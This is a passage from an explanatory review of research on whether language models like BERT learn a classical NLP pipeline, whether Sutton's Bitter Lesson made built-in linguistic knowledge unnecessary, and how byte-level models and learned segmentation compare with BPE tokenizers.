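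In that sense, probes have succeeded on many models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 of them, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. It tested for a word's base form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. Linear probes usually identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, to about 30% in one model. They could identify inflection at every layer, mostly with accuracy above 90%. In control tasks, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks.

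The same layered pattern appeared in all the models despite large differences in design, size and training, so it was not specific to BERT. But because both properties belong to single words, the pattern cannot show that newer models also move from parsing to semantic roles and coreference.

### Readable and used information

The result for inflection also shows why the second step can fail. A probe can read the tense of "walked" in every layer, but that doesn't mean these models work it out again in each one. A Transformer layer adds its results to the vectors it receives, so information can remain readable many layers after the one that produced it. Tenney and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring only what each layer added. Even then, a gain shows only that the information became easier for the probe to extract, and the model might never use it.

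If models did rely on the grammar that probes find, those with more readable grammar might be expected to make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this relationship in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words. The best known, the structural probe, learns a table of weights B that converts each word's vector h into a new one, so that

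‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the parse

In "companies sold cars", each noun is one link from "sold" and two from the other noun, so a good probe gives squared distances of about 1, 1 and 2. A program then builds a tree from the shortest distances, and the probe's score is the share of the tree's links that are correct.

The researchers measured the models' own grammar with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, for example "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself".

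None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation between models (p = 0.117). Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in the test, only the agreement of words such as "themselves" correlated significantly with any probe, and only with two of them. Agarwal and colleagues were cautious even about that result. A control probe that recovered similarities between words, but no sentence structure, significantly predicted accuracy on another phenomenon, irregular word forms.

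A comparison of 32 models could miss a modest effect, or all of the models may represent grammar well enough and fail on BLiMP for other reasons. The results for single sentences are harder to explain this way. On four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only about 40% to 60% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

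The direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to change that information and observe the output. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà identified components of Gemma 2B that handle subject-verb agreement. When the researchers shifted these components' activations for Spanish sentences in a direction taken from English sentences, the model's predicted verb switched between singular and plural. At least some of the grammatical information inside these models therefore affects their output.

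Such experiments are still a minority. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on what Transformers know about syntax and found that only 19% used interventions. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results, and most of the work was on English. The review finds plenty of evidence that the models have grammatical knowledge. The best ones match or exceed people on 7 of the 11 BLiMP categories it compares, but how the models compute the answers is much less clear.

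### Later in the network, or only more spread out?

The third step depends on the order itself. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn calculated how closely each of Tenney's measures followed the pipeline's order across the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer (p = 0.0005), where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity (p = 0.44). With eight tasks, a correlation as weak as 0.319 could easily arise by chance.

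Niu and colleagues also questioned the stronger figure, because the expected layer reflects how widely a task's gains are spread across layers as well as how deep they occur. In a 24-layer network, a task that gains equally from layers 1 to 3 and from no others has an expected layer of 2. A task that gains equally from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. The second task looks much deeper, although both start to improve at layer 1.

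BERT's results had this problem. Tasks later in the pipeline had gains spread more evenly across the layers, and the correlation between a task's place in the pipeline and the concentration of its gains was −0.869. Every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer. Niu and colleagues argued that the data fit equally well with BERT handling grammar and meaning in parallel through all its layers, with meaning more evenly distributed.

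When they ranked the layers by gain instead of averaging layer numbers in their reanalysis, the correlation with the pipeline's order still had a magnitude of 0.793. This was weaker than the correlation with spread, and they called the claim of a pipeline inconclusive at best.

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc. Tenney and colleagues had used one set of layer weights per task for all sentences. GridLoc instead calculates new weights for each sentence, first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers, and passes the resulting mixture to a classifier. They applied GridLoc to the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks, which earlier researchers had grouped as surface (such as sentence length), syntactic (such as the depth of the parse tree) and semantic (such as tense). They repeated each task with 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training.

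The rank correlation between a task's group and its preferred layer was 0.503. It fell to 0.134 without the two surface tasks, so the layers hardly separated syntax from semantics. The preferred layer also varied between sentences and between training runs. For the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, the standard deviation of the preferred layer across sentences was 2.16 layers in a model trained from one random start and 0.78 in a model trained from another.

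The preferred tokens were much more stable. For tense, GridLoc gave most weight to the verb, or to the piece of the verb carrying its ending, in almost every layer. The tree-depth task was the only exception, with weight peaking on average at layer 3.19 for prepositions and 7.33 for nouns. A staged pipeline, by contrast, uses one tagger to label both kinds of word at the same stage.

GridLoc is a weaker challenge to Tenney's order than the reanalysis, because several of its "semantic" tasks, such as identifying tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, are close to grammar. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that such properties are arguably syntactic. If so, it is unsurprising that the layers did not separate them from syntax, and the result provides little evidence about whether semantic roles or coreference come after parsing.

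### Whether later analyses depend on earlier ones

Even if BERT's layers analyzed language in a firm order, BERT would not be a staged pipeline like CoreNLP, because its layers pass on vectors, which can keep several interpretations open, and its developers trained all the layers together. A looser version of the fourth step could still be true if BERT needed its grammatical analysis to work out meaning.

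Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, provide some evidence on this question from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. At each layer, they measured how similarly the model represented the two sentences in each pair, on a scale where 0 means no relation.

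When the vectors preserved word order, sentences with matching grammar had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases started low and peaked in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues think this partly confirms the pipeline's order. Meaning emerges later, but grammar remains prominent through most of the network.

They then removed each kind of information in turn. To isolate a sentence's grammar, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that their different meanings largely cancelled out. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. If X is the sentence's vector and S is one of these averages, the vector without that component is

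X′ = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

For example, if X = (3, 4) and S = (1, 0), then X′ = (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of S.

Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with matching grammar, while removing grammar had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. One would expect this asymmetry if the model's representation of meaning drew on its representation of grammar. But the researchers changed vectors that the model had already computed, so no later layer had to work without the grammar. To test whether meaning depends on grammar in the model, they could remove the grammar partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run.

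## Did computing power make built-in linguistic knowledge unnecessary?

BERT learned what it represents about syntax from text, with no grammar programmed in. Many researchers see this as one case of a wider pattern in AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of that pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation had outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

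Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, in which case the main way to improve a program is to build in what people know about its subject. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

Sutton's essay takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and discusses language only in the passage on speech. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Sutton says this result led to a gradual change in all of NLP, as statistics and computation came to dominate the field. On this account, the trained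 taggers and parsers in CoreNLP belonged to the statistical approach that had succeeded earlier, and systems with learned features later outperformed them.

Sutton writes that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", but that progress then levels off. He sees no conflict in principle between using knowledge and using computation. In practice, he argues, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He recommends building in only general means of discovery, such as search and learning.

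Applied to NLP, the argument is that pipelines encoded what people know about language, and methods that learned from more data with more computation overtook them. On this view, adding that knowledge to a large pretrained model now improves it little, so developers should leave it out.

### Computation or human writing?

Pipelines contained written-down knowledge, such as gazetteers and parse-tree paths, but they also learned a great deal from labelled text. The move to end-to-end models removed designed features and intermediate stages but kept the human analysis in the labels. For example, a role labeller based on BERT still learns PropBank's roles from sentences that people labelled by hand.

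The role-labelling scores clearly show that end-to-end models overtook traditional pipelines. Why they did so is harder to establish, because pretraining increased both the computation and the amount of human-written text. Even the faster computers that Collobert and colleagues counted on would help partly by letting a network train on more text.

One recent experiment comes close to separating the effect of computation from that of training text. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran text through the same layers of a language model four times instead of once. This increased the computation but not the amount of text, and the model's predictions improved. Computation therefore helps by itself, but it cannot replace text, because a network trained on text that never mentioned France or Austria could not learn that the two words have similar uses.

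People gave NLP systems both descriptions of language and examples of it, and over time the systems relied less on the descriptions and more on the examples. This history is good evidence that learning from text works better than using features designed by experts. It is weaker evidence that computation beats human knowledge, because the text contains an enormous amount of that knowledge.

Sutton made a similar point in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him in the interview *Richard Sutton* that people cited his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that the models clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was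 surpassed.

Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and suggested that the training that gave them the goal of solving problems could be extended to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said it always had been in practice, possibly because people become locked into that approach.

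In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but he thinks the finite supply of human text will limit them. His forecast is about what may replace language models and doesn't support putting parsers back into them.

### Adding grammar to a pretrained model

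If pretrained models lacked important grammatical knowledge, teaching them to parse should improve their understanding. In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. They first trained each model to parse using an English treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-made parses, and then fine-tuned it on tasks that depend on meaning.

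For the parsing step, they added a layer that scores each possible link between two words:

score(i, j) = xᵢWxⱼ + b

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the network's vectors for the words, and W and b are learned weights. For each word i, the parser picks the j with the highest score as the word that i depends on. In "companies sold cars", it should pick "sold" for both nouns. Training adjusted the whole network, so that what the network learned about parsing could affect its performance on later tasks. The RoBERTa version attached 93.0% of words correctly, so the training on parsing had worked.

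The table gives accuracy in per cent on the later tasks.

| Task | BERT | BERT after parsing | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (MultiNLI) | 84.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Entailment with misleading word overlap (HANS) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| Recognizing paraphrases (PAWS) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 60.7 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

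BERT gained 3.4 points on HANS, where grammar matters most, but RoBERTa lost 2.9. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned the relevant knowledge from its larger pretraining. To check whether learning to parse had overwritten something useful, they also tested a version in which they froze the original weights during parsing training and trained only small added layers. This version produced no significant gains either.

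Training on parsing seemed to help more in other languages, but much of the gain came from the extra text in those languages. The researchers trained a multilingual BERT to parse Turkish, fine-tuned it on English reasoning questions, and tested it on Turkish ones. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.4%. When they instead trained the model to predict hidden words in the same Turkish sentences, accuracy still reached 56.4%, so most of the gain came from the additional Turkish text. In Chinese, parsing raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.4% and hidden-word prediction raised it to 63.2%, so the extra text accounted for only about half of the gain.

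Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, instead gave BERT a parse of each sentence as an additional input. They added a network that passes information along the links of the parse, so in "companies sold cars", "companies" exchanges information directly with "sold" but not with "cars". In one version this network processes BERT's output, and in the other BERT's own layers use the network's output.

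The benefit depended on where the parses came from. These are the results of the second version on the *Journal* role-labelling test:

| Parses given to BERT | Links correct in the parses | Role-labelling F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.48 |
| From a general-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.36 |
| From a parser trained on similar text | 92.7% | 87.52 |
| Made by people | – | 90.97 |

Hand-made parses raised the score by 3.5 points, while automatic ones added almost nothing. He and colleagues had found a similar but less pronounced difference before BERT. Hand-made parses also raised the score of a large RoBERTa by two points, so they were still useful with a stronger model. Even hand-made parses did not help with named entities.

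The gain on roles shows that correct parses contain useful information that BERT does not supply. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, because PropBank's annotators marked the roles on hand-made trees, so a correct tree reveals where many of the roles begin and end. A working system, however, has to use automatic parses, and Sachan and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in these was largely redundant with what BERT had learned.

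Both experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, which are small by current standards. Grammar has helped more clearly when a model has little text to learn from. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) found that training a model to generate parses along with sentences improved its grasp of syntax when training data was scarce. *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision* (2021) reported preliminary evidence that labeling each word's grammatical function made pretraining more robust. These results fit Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps early and matters less as learning scales up.

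### The tokenizer as a surviving stage

Language models still contain one separately built stage, the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed list before the network processes it. The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard for large language models. BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair.

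Suppose a tiny training text contains "car" five times, "cars" four times and "cat" three times. The pair c + a occurs 12 times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "ca". The pair ca + r now occurs nine times, so the second merge creates "car". The pair car + s occurs four times, so the third merge creates "cars". If merging stops there, "cars" is one token, "cat" is "ca" followed by "t", and the unseen word "carts" becomes "car", "t" and "s". Real tokenizers keep merging until they reach a chosen number of tokens, such as 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.

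The merges come from counts, so BPE contains much less linguistic knowledge than a parser. But developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, so the model cannot correct a bad split and has no direct access to the letters inside a token. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues measured the effect on a spelling test in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024). A subword model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.1%, and their byte-level model of the same size scored 99.9%. The subword models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better on a set of such tasks, but the largest still scored only 80.8%, compared with 99.9% for its byte-level counterpart.

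Tokenizers remain in use mainly because they save computation. A token covers about four bytes of English, so a model that reads single bytes must process roughly four times as many positions. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models given the same training compute.

The Byte Latent Transformer reduces the cost by grouping bytes into patches. A small model first reads the text and estimates how uncertain each next byte is, using the entropy

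H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of byte v. A new patch starts where H exceeds a threshold. After "The capital of France is", the first letter of the answer is fairly uncertain, but after "P" the rest of "Paris" is easy to predict and can stay in one patch. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a large Transformer processes these vectors, and another small network turns the result back into bytes.

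With 8 billion parameters and equal training computation, this model averaged 61.1 on seven tests, compared with 60.0 for a model with Llama 3's tokenizer. The comparison slightly favours the byte model, because the researchers lowered its entropy threshold after training, which improved its scores but required more steps per text. A separately trained model also set the boundaries, so the design still had a separate stage for splitting text.

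Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained the segmentation together with everything else and presented this as a step in the spirit of Sutton's essay. Their model, H-Net, compares learned vectors for neighbouring bytes:

pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

Here q and k are two learned transformations of each byte's vector, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. A new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5. If the cosine is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the chunk continues. If the cosine is −0.2, p is 0.6 and a new chunk starts.

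Such yes-or-no decisions are hard to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the decision. H-Net therefore blends the output for an uncertain chunk with the output for the previous chunk, in proportions set by p. The blend changes gradually with p, so training can adjust p in the right direction. A second level can then group the chunks into larger ones.

Hwang and colleagues trained several variants on the same data, using about as much computation per byte as a subword Transformer. Each score is an average accuracy across seven tests.

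| How the model groups bytes | Computation of a 760-million-parameter subword model | Computation of a 1.3-billion-parameter subword model |
|---|---|---|
| BPE tokenizer | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| No grouping (Transformer on bytes) | 44.1 | – |
| Every six bytes | 51.6 | – |
| At spaces and similar characters | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| Learned, one level | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Learned, two levels | 55.5 | 58.2 |

Learned segmentation with two levels performed best at both sizes. With one level, however, it did no better overall on English than a simple rule based on human knowledge, which starts a new chunk after each space. Most of the learned boundaries were at spaces. The rule is less useful for Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. On a Chinese test of pronoun resolution, H-Net scored 66.3, compared with 59.9 for the subword model.

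Fixed groups of bytes do badly in other work too. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares two models of about 350 million parameters, one using BPE and the other using four-byte patches, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The BPE model scored 0.916 bits per byte and the patch model 0.963. This measure is the number of bits a model needs to encode the correct text, divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower is better. For example, a model that gives a four-byte word a probability of 1/16 needs four bits for it, or one bit per byte. The patch model did better on a character-manipulation test (53.7% to 40.0%) but worse on factual recall (7.0% to 16.5%).

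The comparison used a single pair of small models, and the result for computer code depended heavily on the test procedure. The BPE model scored 0.600 bits per byte when both models were given the same context, but 0.843 when it was tested on passages longer than those in its training. The second procedure would have made the byte model look better on code.

The tokenizer's advantage appears to shrink as compute budgets grow. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that shorter tokens become preferable at larger scale. At its highest budget, models that could use only 10% or 25% of the BPE vocabulary predicted text slightly better than a model that could use all of it. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) likewise concluded that the disadvantage of using bytes largely disappears as models that generate text in order get larger.

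Plain byte models may also develop their own units. When Wang and colleagues had one copy words run together without spaces, its middle layers repeatedly drew information from a few positions near the ends of words. They then made seven of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes at a time, without retraining. The model performed nearly as well as before, whereas the same change made a subword model perform much worse.

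The evidence on tokenization therefore partly supports Sutton's advice. Learning can replace the fixed list of tokens, and in moderate-sized models it already performs better with the same amount of computation. But H-Net's designers still chose the number of levels, a target for chunk length and the idea that boundaries fall where neighbouring vectors differ. Sutton allows for this general sort of structure, noting that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. His advice to leave built-in knowledge out is sound for detailed descriptions of language, but much less so for a model's design assumptions in general.

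### Where explicit linguistic analysis is still useful

A tagger or parser remains the natural tool when the user wants the labels themselves. A linguist who wants to count passive verbs in a million sentences needs every sentence labeled with the same categories in the same format. A small dedicated program can do this on an ordinary processor. A prompted language model takes more computation per sentence and may need fine-tuning to follow the labeling scheme consistently. Glavaš and Vulić excluded such research from their negative result and called the value of explicit syntax there self-evident.

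They also doubted that supervised parsing would disappear from language understanding, because grammar can still guide learning where there is too little text for large-scale pretraining. Many of the world's languages have too little text, but they often lack treebanks too, so a parser cannot easily make up for the shortage.

Linguistic knowledge has kept a larger role in building datasets and tests, as Juri Opitz, Shira Wein and Nathan Schneider have argued. One such test is HANS, whose designers suspected that models judged entailment by counting shared words and wrote sentence pairs in which grammar makes that shortcut fail. "The buyer was praised by the seller" does not entail "The buyer praised the seller", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. BERT scored 84.1% on ordinary entailment questions and 53.3% on HANS, barely better than guessing. The ordinary questions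 had not exposed this weakness, and writing sentences that did took knowledge of grammar.
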